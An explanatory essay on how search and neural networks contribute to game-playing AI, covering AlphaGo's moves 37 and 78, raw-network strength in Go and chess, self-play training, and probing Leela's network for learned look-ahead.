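Silver and colleagues had already published the kind of data that would give a fuller answer. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, their 2016 paper shows the value network's estimate after each candidate move, the separate averages in the tree from the value network and from the rollouts, the imitation network's probabilities, each move's share of the visits and the principal variation. The same numbers for move 37 would show whether the value network favoured it from the start, and a record of how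 they changed during the search would show when the move took the lead.

No such record for move 37 seems to be public, though DeepMind did release some of AlphaGo's assessments of the match. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) describes commentaries by the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang that include the program's evaluations during play. An overall evaluation gives AlphaGo's estimate of how well it was doing, but dividing the credit for a move between the network and search also requires the prior, the visit counts and the separate estimates from the value network and the rollouts.

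### Move 78 in the fourth game

Lee played white in game 4, on 13 March, and AlphaGo had the better position for the first half of the game. Lee then wedged a stone between two black ones at move 78. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180. Silver cancelled the team's plans for the next day so they could look for the fault, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

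Google gave this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and a prior that low can keep an opponent's strong reply out of the tree. With the numbers used above for move 37, the search at move 77 would have needed about 40,000 visits to the position before the wedge to try the wedge once. Only some of the visits at the root reach that position, so AlphaGo could have chosen move 77 after barely searching the best reply to it.

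The wedge's low prior can't fully explain AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, because Lee had already played the wedge and its prior no longer mattered. The low prior could still have wasted some of AlphaGo's search time. AlphaGo kept searching while Lee was thinking, and after he moved, it kept the part of its tree that followed from his move. If it had given the wedge few visits, AlphaGo lost most of that work when Lee played it. But it could then devote all its visits to the new position, and it still chose a bad reply.

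Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the mistake came at move 79 but that AlphaGo's evaluation didn't reflect it until around move 87. He explained that he meant the value network's output, which gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. So the value network overrated AlphaGo's position for several moves after the mistake. More search would help only if it reached positions where the damage was visible, as with KataGo's cyclic groups.

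Aja Huang, another member of the team, emphasized the policy network more. In a talk at a Dutch university in June 2016, he said that it hadn't guided the search to the right continuation after move 78. The two accounts are compatible, because if the policy network gives the key moves low priors, the search rarely reaches the positions that would correct the value network's estimate. The rollouts might not have helped much either, since a policy that predicts one expert move in four will often go wrong in a fight that requires an exact sequence.

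If the two moves had similar priors, AlphaGo probably treated them differently because of what its search found after trying them. Good early results would have led the search to explore move 37 repeatedly. After move 78, the value network still favoured Black, so the search had little reason to explore White's best continuation. This explanation fits what is known about both games, but only the search records could confirm it. It also assumes that AlphaGo didn't change between the games. A participant in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the time of the match, reports that a developer had said in an interview that the same version would play throughout.

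Huang also said the team had since corrected the weakness, and that the new version answered move 78 properly and kept Black's advantage. If that is right, the wedge didn't win by force, because a correct reply would have left Lee behind. It was still the best kind of move to play from a worse position, since it set a problem that AlphaGo failed to solve.

Spectators had trouble recognising such errors as they happened. In game 5, one commentator thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Hassabis wrote that it might instead have been a creative and effective new move. AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't show whether the move was a mistake.

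### What later programs make of the two moves

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an informal analysis with KataGo, supports move 37. KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit, but only after exchanging one pair of moves elsewhere. This suggests that the move was good but AlphaGo's timing was slightly off. The analysis used one version of KataGo, and a different version or a longer search might choose another order.

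It is hard to find published priors and values from modern networks for either move, or a careful evaluation of move 78 by a modern program. The game records are public, so anyone with KataGo could produce these and then test each move with the search removed or the prior flattened.

The results would show how good the moves are and how easily a modern program finds them, but not how AlphaGo found move 37. KataGo's prior comes from self-play, while AlphaGo's came from predicting human moves. Even if KataGo gave the shoulder hit a prior of 30%, the 1 in 10,000 estimate for human players in 2016 could still be correct.

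## How well the network plays without search

Without AlphaGo's search records, nobody can determine exactly how much the network and the search each contributed to move 37. But researchers can measure how strong such networks are by having them play whole games without search. A network that plays at master level this way must find many good moves on its own.

### Go

In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, the network that predicts human moves had a rating of 1,517 when it played alone, compared with 2,890 for the full program on a single machine. Without any search, the policy network that had improved through games against itself won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

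AlphaGo Zero's network was far stronger. Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament where it always played the move with the highest prior, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, was rated 3,144. The raw network's expected score is about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors. Against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, its expected score is only about 2%.

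With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, which was 2,130 points higher than its network alone. Taken literally, that gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Such wins are too rare to measure in a match, so the estimate depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. The search was also fairly large. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed it could run up to 20,000 in five seconds, though the larger network used in this tournament would have allowed fewer.

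### Chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran AlphaZero and Leela with the policy output alone, with the value output alone, and with a search of 400 visits. They also included Stockfish and their own transformers, which they had trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Each pair of programs played 400 games. The programs also tried 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which counted as solved only if every move was correct.

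| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 visits | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 visits | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
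| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

A search of 400 visits added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. Leela with search should therefore score about 96% against its policy alone. These gains are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, but that doesn't show that chess needs less search than Go, because the chess programs searched far fewer positions and frequent draws keep chess ratings closer together.

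### Why "value only" is already a one-move search

"Value only" play still involves a complete search to a depth of one move, because the value output can't choose a move from the current position alone. Ruoss and colleagues therefore compared the positions one move ahead, as Leela's "valuehead" mode does. The rules of chess supply these positions, and with about 30 legal moves, evaluating them takes about 30 forward passes.

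Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, this method ignores the prior. It evaluates the position after each legal move exactly once, so in the earlier worked example it would immediately choose sacrifice B over quiet move A. But if the network misjudges the position after the sacrifice, the program does no further evaluation that could correct the error.

Moving from the policy alone to a one-move search gave both programs about two thirds of their total improvement on puzzles. Leela's policy failed 11.4% of the puzzles, its one-move search 4.1% and its full search 0.4%. The same step gave only 22% of Leela's total Elo gain and 31% of AlphaZero's. This is likely because puzzles contain a clear win, which the value output can often detect after the first move. Ordinary games include many positions where the moves differ less in quality, and deeper search may matter more there.

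Leela's policy took an average of 4.3 milliseconds per move. The value-only version, which searches one move ahead, took 116.8 milliseconds, about as long as the search with 400 visits, because Ruoss and colleagues ran it on one position at a time.

### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues' own transformers instead receive the current position and one legal move, and predict the chance of winning after that move. They also run once for every legal move, but they never receive the resulting position and have to compute the move's effect internally. That makes them closer to a raw network than the value-only programs are.

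Stockfish supplied the training data by evaluating 15.3 billion combinations of position and move from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds for each. The largest transformer reached an Elo rating of 2,299, while Stockfish with the same time limit was rated 412 points higher. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

In blitz games on Lichess, the largest transformer was rated 2,895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. The network doesn't receive the earlier moves of the game, so the program checked whether its next move would cause a draw by repetition. In overwhelmingly won positions, the transformer could also switch among several winning moves without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this,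 the program used Stockfish to choose among them. These additions helped the transformer finish games, but they don't explain how it reached winning positions.

The form of the training data also affects how well a network plays alone. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks on 40 million examples each: one to predict Stockfish's best move, one to evaluate positions and one to evaluate moves. The network that predicted the best move was about 250 Elo points weaker than the other two. The researchers suspect that most of this gap would close if it learned from a full distribution over moves, since a single best move carries no information about the alternatives. Part of a policy network's weakness may therefore come from its training and not from the lack of a one-move search.

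### Why ratings of Leela's network disagree

Published ratings of Leela's policy range from under 1,400 to over 2,600. Most are for the same network, T82, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, but Jenner and colleagues, who examined its internals, describe a transformer. The highest rating comes from a slightly smaller Leela network, used by a Lichess bot called LazyBot, which had blitz and rapid ratings over 2,600. Jenner and colleagues, who cite these ratings, expect T82 to be somewhat stronger.

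| Rating | Network | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,600 | LazyBot's network | Lichess, blitz and rapid | Jenner and colleagues |
| 2,292 | T82 | Tournament against other programs | Ruoss and colleagues |
| 2,224 | T82 | Lichess, mostly against bots | Ruoss and colleagues |
| 2,268 | T82 | Tournament against policies read from its own earlier layers | Sandmann and colleagues |
| 2,306 | T82 | Lichess, bullet | Sandmann and colleagues |
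| 2,099 | T82 | Lichess, blitz | Sandmann and colleagues |
| 2,237 | T82 | Lichess, rapid | Sandmann and colleagues |
| 1,367 | T82 | Tournament with randomly drawn moves | Sandmann and colleagues |

Much of the rating difference between LazyBot and T82 is probably due to their different opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer was rated 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 when it played mostly bots. They suggest that humans resign lost games while bots play on, that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings drift apart, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. If LazyBot played mostly humans, its rating could be hundreds of points higher for the same reasons.

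A policy network takes a few milliseconds per move whether the game lasts two minutes or twenty, so it can't play better in rapid games than in bullet. Its ratings differ across time controls because its opponents have more or less time to think, and because Lichess keeps a separate scale for each time control. Some ratings also come from few games. Ruoss and colleagues' figure of 2,224 is based on 37 games.

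Playing strength depends most on how the program chooses a move from the network's probabilities. In most of these tests, it played the most probable move. When Sandmann and colleagues instead drew each move at random according to its probability, the rating fell from 2,268 to 1,367. A program that draws moves this way plays a bad move with a 5% probability about once in 20 tries, and one such blunder can lose a game. Their Lichess bots drew moves at random only for the first five moves by each side, to vary the openings.

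The two tournament ratings for T82 agree closely, but Sandmann and colleagues fixed their scale to Ruoss and colleagues' result of 2,292, so the agreement isn't fully independent. A rating of about 2,300 on this scale is reasonable for T82 without search under similar conditions.

### Newer networks

Leela's developers have since built stronger networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) explains why they moved from convolutional networks to transformers. A convolution combines information from neighbouring squares, so a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. In a transformer, each square can use information from any other square directly, which suits chess because bishops and queens can cross the whole board.

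The design is called Chessformer, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *Chessformer*. This version adjusts the connections between squares to the position. In endgames, for example, some connections follow king moves. The researchers trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself with 600 nodes per move. They compared it with an older convolutional Leela network of about the same size, on a rating scale anchored to Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer.

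| Network | Policy only: Elo | Policy only: puzzles | Value only: Elo | Value only: puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional Leela | 2,096 | 82.1% | 2,168 | 92.5% |
| Chessformer Leela | 2,374 | 93.5% | 2,466 | 97.2% |

The Chessformer, using a single forward pass without search, beat the older network with one-move search by 206 points and solved slightly more puzzles. It needed about a thirtieth of the computation.

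The Chessformer added over 100 Elo points to the full engine at each of three time controls, a large gain for a top engine but well below the 278 points it added to the policy alone. Search seems to make up for some of the older network's errors, although draws between strong engines also keep ratings close. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks won three online computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

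AlphaGo Zero had shown the same dependence in Go. Two changes to AlphaGo Lee's network design, with the search kept fixed, each added about 600 Elo points. The first was a newer kind of convolutional network, and the second was combining policy and value in a single network. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but the program played better because its value estimates improved and it ran more efficiently.

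### What more search buys

The first AlphaZero paper, from 2017, tested how strength grows with thinking time. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or the shogi program Elmo. This was evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for these games. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since Stockfish had no neural network at the time.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less computation during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off holds only until the search is down to a single node.

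The later chess results show a similar trade-off, though the experiments weren't designed to measure its rate. Leela's one-move search came within 52 points of AlphaZero's search with 400 visits and solved slightly more puzzles. The networks differ in size, design and training, so Jones's factor of 15 can't be applied to this comparison. The Chessformer results also show that a better network still helps when the program has time to search, at least at the three time controls tested.

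*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2021) examines MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The study removed or restricted planning at different stages in tasks ranging from simulated movement to Atari games and Go on a small board. Planning helped most during learning, by improving both the policy's training targets and the data the program collected. Shallow planning was usually enough, except in the hardest reasoning tasks.

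For many of MuZero's tasks, a trained network can act well with little search. High-level Go and chess depend more on search. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network lost 2,130 points and Leela's lost 566, even though both were trained with the help of search.

### Strong networks and rare moves

Two programs of equal strength can differ in how often they find a winning tactic. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy and the largest transformer were seven Elo points apart, but the transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Leela's policy solved 88.6%. Leela must have made up the difference in other kinds of positions, so its rating is a poor guide to whether its network would find a particular sacrifice.

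An overall puzzle score also combines easy and hard positions. Ruoss and colleagues sorted their puzzles by Lichess rating, which reflects how often people solve them and ranged from 399 to 2,867. Stockfish did best at every level, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and then the largest transformer. Sandmann and colleagues found that T82's policy solved a smaller share of puzzles at each higher difficulty level.

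However, Lichess ratings measure difficulty for people. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that are difficult for a network, keeping those in which a much smaller Leela network gave each of the solver's moves a prior of at most 10%. With this filter, Sandmann and colleagues collected 23,601 puzzles that T82's policy solves and the 8,648 in which it picks the wrong first move. That is one failure for every 2.7 successes, compared with one for every 7.8 in the general collection. Both sets leave out some puzzles, including those that no layer of the network solves, so the ratio isn't an exact success rate. Still, it suggests that T82 does much worse on puzzles where the weaker network gave the correct moves low priors.

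A surprising move by a raw network may be unsound. Ruoss and colleagues asked strong players to review their transformer's games. The reviewers found a correct long-term sacrifice of a rook for a lesser piece, but also a piece sacrifice that was unjustified by Stockfish's evaluation and worked only because the opponent blundered six moves later. In another game, the transformer captured a defended knight with its rook and rated its own position as better. Stockfish did not, and the reviewers agreed with Stockfish's evaluation. One move later, the transformer's evaluation had changed too, so looking one move further ahead might have prevented the mistake.

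Newer networks still make simple errors of this kind. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, which Jenner and colleagues describe as stronger than T82. In one position, White can checkmate in one move with a queen capture on h7. BT4 gave that move a prior of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%, so the raw network would have missed the checkmate. A search would try the queen capture within its first few visits and recognize the checkmate from the rules of chess, without another network evaluation.

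## How training turns search results into network intuition

A search would have corrected BT4's missed checkmate. Self-play training builds such corrections into the network. The program records how the search divided its visits among the legal moves, then trains the network to give the same proportions without searching. A move that the raw network now plays without searching may therefore be one that search first found earlier in training.

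### The training loop

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero by repeating four steps.

1. The program plays a game against itself and runs a search before every move.
2. For each position, it stores the share of the root visits that each legal move received. After the game it adds the result, which is 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its prior comes closer to the visit shares and its value comes closer to the result.
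4. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next games.

The loop works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the prior that guided it. The visit shares are therefore better move probabilities than the network's own, so training the network to match them can improve it.

AlphaGo Zero's developers let a new network take over self-play only if it beat the best earlier one by a set margin. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped this check and updated a single network continually. In a later AlphaZero run of a million training steps, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021) switched self-play to the newest network every 1,000 steps and drew training examples from the latest million positions. Old searches drop out of the data, so the network learns from searches guided by a slightly older version of itself.

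Training minimises a single number, the loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + c · ‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game and v is the network's value. If v is 0.5, this term is 0.25 after a win and 2.25 after a loss.
- π is a move's share of the visits and p is its prior. The sum runs over all legal moves, and the term is smallest when every prior equals its visit share.
- θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. This term penalises large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting, and c sets how much it counts. (It is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.)

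The prior learns from the search, and the value learns from the game's result. The training loss doesn't include the averages the search computes inside its tree. If the search examines a sacrifice and the program then plays something else, the value output gets no direct training on the position after the sacrifice.

### One move through the loop

In the earlier worked example, a search of 800 visits ended with the quiet move A still ahead of sacrifice B. The training target still gives B its share of the visits, 0.25, which is 25 times its prior of 0.01. Training can therefore raise the network's prior for a move even if the search discovered it too late to choose it.

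B also accounts for most of the second term of the loss, about 1.15 of 1.53, although it received only a quarter of the visits. This is because the logarithm heavily penalises a tiny prior on a move that received a substantial share of the search's visits.

A single training step changes the prior very little, but similar positions keep coming up. Suppose B's prior in such positions rises to 0.10 and later to 0.55. The table shows the results of repeating the 800-visit search at each stage, with the same values and settings as before.

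| Stage of training | Prior of A | Prior of B | Visits before B's first | Final visits, A and B | Training target for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.01 | 598 | 598 and 202 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.10 | 15 | 67 and 733 | 0.92 |
| Late | 0.35 | 0.55 | None | 34 and 766 | 0.96 |

In the middle stage, the raw network would still play A, but the search switches to B almost immediately. In the late stage, the raw network plays B without any search.

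The priors in the table are invented, and in real training the values would change too. For the first 30 moves of each game, McGrath and colleagues' program chose moves at random in proportion to their visits. It would therefore play B about a quarter of the time at that stage, and the results of those games would train the values of the positions that follow B. After the first 30 moves, it always played the most-visited move, which would still be A.

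### Moves the search never tries

If B's prior had been 0.0001, the search would have used up its 800 visits long before it tried B. B's training target would then be zero, and training would push its prior down further, making the search even less likely to find B later.

Root noise and high starting values help break this cycle. One visit in 800 gives a target of 0.00125, more than ten times B's prior in this case. But bad moves receive such visits too, so exploration also adds errors to the targets. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that searching with a noisy prior isn't guaranteed to improve on the network's own policy, and that some of AlphaZero's methods work poorly in small searches. With only 16 visits, for example, the noise could largely determine which moves the search tries.

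Trying the move doesn't help if the value output for the resulting position is wrong. For most of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues tested, the training target would favour the correct move, but in the 49 where the training search failed, it would favour a wrong one. Game results can eventually correct the value if the program reaches such positions and plays on. McGrath and colleagues' program resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, except in the fifth of its games that it always played to the end. Those games give the network a chance to learn that it has wrongly evaluated some positions as lost.

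### One answer for the game, another for the training

In *Interesting top policy move*, KataGo's developer, who writes on a Go forum as lightvector, describes a position where KataGo's favourite move struck him as interesting. The raw network also ranked that move first by a wide margin, so it could have produced the move without search. Earlier in training, though, the network may have rated moves of this kind low until searches promoted them. A test on the finished program can confirm that the network now finds the move alone, but not that it learned to do so from search.

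To check whether search found a move before the network learned it, researchers need networks saved at different points in training, which they can run with and without search. If an early network finds the move only with search and a later one finds it alone, that is good evidence that search found it first, though it doesn't prove that those particular searches taught the network the move.

Earlier searches probably didn't shape the prior probability AlphaGo gave to move 37, because that prior seems to have come from a network trained on human games. Those searches could only have influenced the value network.

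The source of the training targets makes a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-play network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. KataGo's *Extra Networks* similarly includes a network trained to predict the moves of human players of all ranks. Comparing its prior for a move with the self-play network's would help separate moves that people find surprising from moves the program itself rates as unlikely.

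The prior also changes as the searches change. After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak move in the corner. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was an invasion that professionals also play, and later it preferred a new variation. A test at 47 hours would have measured a preference that later training replaced.

### Positions no search examined

Most positions in a new game never occurred in training, so the network can't recall what a search found there. It also had little chance to memorise the positions that did occur. AlphaGo Zero's first run used about 1.4 billion training examples from 4.9 million games, so if a game lasts around 200 moves, the network trained on each position only once or twice on average.

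Training on a search that favors a sacrifice in one position also changes the network's prior in many others. In some of them the sacrifice works, and the raw network finds a good move that no search has checked. In others a small difference, such as an extra defender, makes the sacrifice fail, but the network may still give it a high prior. In both cases the network applies a general response learned from earlier searches to a new position, so search did not discover the move itself.

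A network can also learn intuition from a different program's search, as the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations did. How a network compresses so much calculation is less clear. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, whose background is in robotics, said he had always found it mysterious that a ten-layer network could stand in for such a deep search.

### Which comes first in Hex

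In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the search or the network acquires a concept first. They studied an AlphaZero-style program from Jones's work on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. The program played on a 9×9 board, and they examined networks saved at 21 points in its training.

The nine chosen concepts are ones that human players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour are separated by two empty cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Six more concepts also concern connecting stones or breaking through. The remaining two concern cells that neither player should fill, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result.

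Lovering and colleagues tested whether the network represents a concept by using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from one layer's activations whether the concept is on the board. For each concept, they generated about 2,500 boards, some with the concept and some without. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. The probe's advantage over this control measures how much the layer encodes about the concept itself.

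Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use each concept. For the seven useful concepts, they built boards where the program wins if it plays the right replies and loses otherwise. In a bridge test, White enters one of the two cells and Black has to take the other. They ran the tests both with the search and with the raw policy.

The search began to pass the tests about halfway through training, before the raw policy did. Test scores also rose 5% above their starting level before probe scores did. Both levelled off near the end of training. By then the program could use all seven useful concepts to win. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds the concepts first and the network absorbs them as it learns to match the search.

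The value output might instead have learned to recognise a bridge first and then led the search to it. But the tests favour the search, because the right move often wins at once or within a few moves, so a search can pass by reaching the end of the game without any real concept. The comparison between tests and probes is also rough, since a 5% gain in games won is not equivalent to a 5% gain in a classifier's accuracy.

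The network also contributed early. The correct moves began to stand out from the alternatives before the program reliably chose them, so it is hard to separate what the search discovered from what the network absorbed. Lovering and colleagues did not alter the network's representations to see whether its play changed, and they make no causal claim. The study's best evidence for the loop is its comparison of the search and the raw policy on the same boards.

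The program had more trouble with unhelpful cells, which can't affect the result. At the end of training, it still filled them in 25% of those tests. One possible explanation is that the loss rewards winning but not winning quickly. Once every move wins, the search has little basis for favoring the useful one, so its results give the network nothing to learn about that move.

### When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

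McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network for a much larger set of concepts. They took some from the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety, and wrote 116 more, including forks and pins. They trained the probes on positions from human games and compared the results with those from probes on the network's input and probes trained to predict random numbers.

Many concepts became easier to read from the network around step 32,000 of a million-step training run. The probe for Stockfish's overall score began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, it explained more than 75% of the variation in that score when applied to the tenth of the network's 20 layers or any later one. The network's preferred opening moves also changed rapidly in this period. The timing was very similar in a second training run.

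Early in training, piece counts best predicted the network's value output, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. A value output based mainly on piece counts will rate most sacrifices as mistakes, so searches at that stage would give them few visits unless the compensation appeared soon.

The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. They connect this with the training loss, because predicting how a search will divide its visits among moves requires anticipating some of the consequences the search would find.

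These results fit the account from Hex but don't test it, since McGrath and colleagues examined only the network and not whether the search handled a concept before the network did. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and it can only test for concepts that people have already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) avoids this last limit. It extracts concepts from AlphaZero's network without naming them in advance, partly by using AlphaZero's training history to choose complex positions. AlphaZero's games had features that human games lack, and the researchers checked that another AI agent could learn each concept. Since AlphaZero never trained on human games, it must have learned this through self-play.

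### KataGo's extra weight for disagreements

Most positions teach the prior little, because search and network already agree. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post by KataGo's developer on the trading firm's blog, describes a change that makes the training concentrate on the others. KataGo includes positions more often if the visit shares differ strongly from the prior. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

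Σ π · log(π / p)

It is zero when the network and the search agree. For sacrifice B, it would be about 1.0 in the early stage of the table, 1.9 in the middle and 0.4 in the late stage. B would get the most extra training in the middle stage, when the search clearly prefers it and the network doesn't yet. The developer found the change a mild improvement. The change can't help with a move that the search never visits, because that move's visit share is zero.

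### Starting from known blind spots

For such moves, KataGo's developer changed the positions that self-play starts from. His test case was problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed for Go, and earlier programs missed most of its key ideas. He trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, with about 70% of the games starting from positions in the problem. A sixth of those games began at its first position, and the rest began somewhere in the lines that people or KataGo had explored. He didn't tell the program which moves people considered best.

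One of the strangest moves in the human solution, the "guzumi", appeared in KataGo's preferred lines only in the last few days. By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising human tactics and suggested three new moves that changed the likely result from a three-point win for Black to a win for White by one or two points.

The choice of starting positions probably helped. If some games began after a move that the search was not yet exploring, the value output could still learn how good that move was. The search's first visit to the move would then return a good value, as in the earlier worked example. In that case, people deserve part of the credit, because they had found the lines that led to those positions. KataGo's developer asked whether it would have explored enough if every game had started from the problem's first position.

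It was a single, informal run, and in some lines KataGo still needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move. According to *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, a site devoted to the problem, later training found KataGo's best line in less than four months, and KataGo kept to it for seven more despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. The site acknowledges that KataGo may still have overlooked a crucial move.

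Blind spots also occur in ordinary openings. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, lightvector shows surprising tactics in a popular corner sequence, which he analysed after giving KataGo special training. He writes that some of these tactics can be outright blind spots for programs "if trained without aid".

Since December 2022, KataGo's main training run has included hand-written positions to counter cyclic attacks, but these didn't protect it from other weaknesses. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a "gift" attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no apparent reason. The attack won 91% of its games against a December 2023 network that used 512 visits of search per move.

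## Experiments that find look-ahead inside Leela's network

Training teaches the network to predict, in a single forward pass, how a search would divide its visits. It could learn to recognise types of position in which a certain move tends to work, to compute some of the future moves that the search would have tried, or both. McGrath and colleagues' probes suggested that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. Jenner and colleagues tested more specifically whether Leela's network represents particular future moves, and whether those representations affect the move it chooses now.

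When the raw network plays a brilliant move such as a sound sacrifice, it does so without search. If it chose the move partly because it represented the follow-up, then "intuition" is an incomplete description of how it found the move.

Look-ahead here means that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its present move. Jenner told Filan in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that he and his colleagues settled for this broader criterion, though ideally they would have found a clear search tree inside the network.

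### One set of numbers per square

The experiments use T82, the 15-layer Leela network from the earlier rating comparisons. Its developers trained it on searches guided by an older Leela network. T82 normally takes the last eight positions of the game as input. Jenner and colleagues trained it slightly further so that it plays equally well from the current position alone, because altering one position is much easier than inventing an altered history.

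T82 treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit that a language model uses for a word or part of a word. It represents each square with a list of 768 numbers, called activations, and each layer updates all 64 lists. At the end, the network computes a move's score from only two lists, those of the square the piece leaves (the source square) and the square where it lands (the target square).

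Because of this, Jenner and colleagues looked for information about future moves on the squares of those moves. If the network stores information about its present move on that move's squares, it might do the same for future moves.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect T82 to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions where the best move is hard to find without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions.

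- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gives none of the player's moves a prior above 10%.
- T82 gives each of the player's moves a prior of at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%. The reply is then fairly obvious, and there is only one third move to look for.

Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. They discarded most of the others because the weak network could solve them.

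The weak network therefore gives the solutions a low probability, while T82 does not. The solutions also include unusually many sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because the opponent captures the piece there. The weak network probably fails more often when the right move gives up a piece, so selecting its failures also selects sacrifices.

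Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles T82 fails because they wouldn't have known which future moves to look for. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the experiments on such puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead.

### Swapping activations between two positions

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If T82 chooses the knight move without representing the rook move, its activations on h4 shouldn't be especially important.

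Activation patching tests this by copying part of the network's internal state from one position to another.

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, in which that move no longer works, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but after one chosen layer, replace the activations on one square with those saved from the altered position.
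4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means the replaced activations held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues repeated the test for each square and each layer.

The choice of altered position is important because some changes spoil the move for an obvious reason. If an added enemy pawn could simply capture the knight, for example, patching would reveal little about look-ahead. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept only those that reduced T82's prior for the original best move to below 10%. They rejected a candidate if the weak network also rated the move much lower, or if the position became clearly better for the player, since this often meant that another move had become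 extremely good.

They picked the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least. The alteration therefore strongly affects T82's choice but barely affects the weak network's output. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, on the file the rook attacks from h4.

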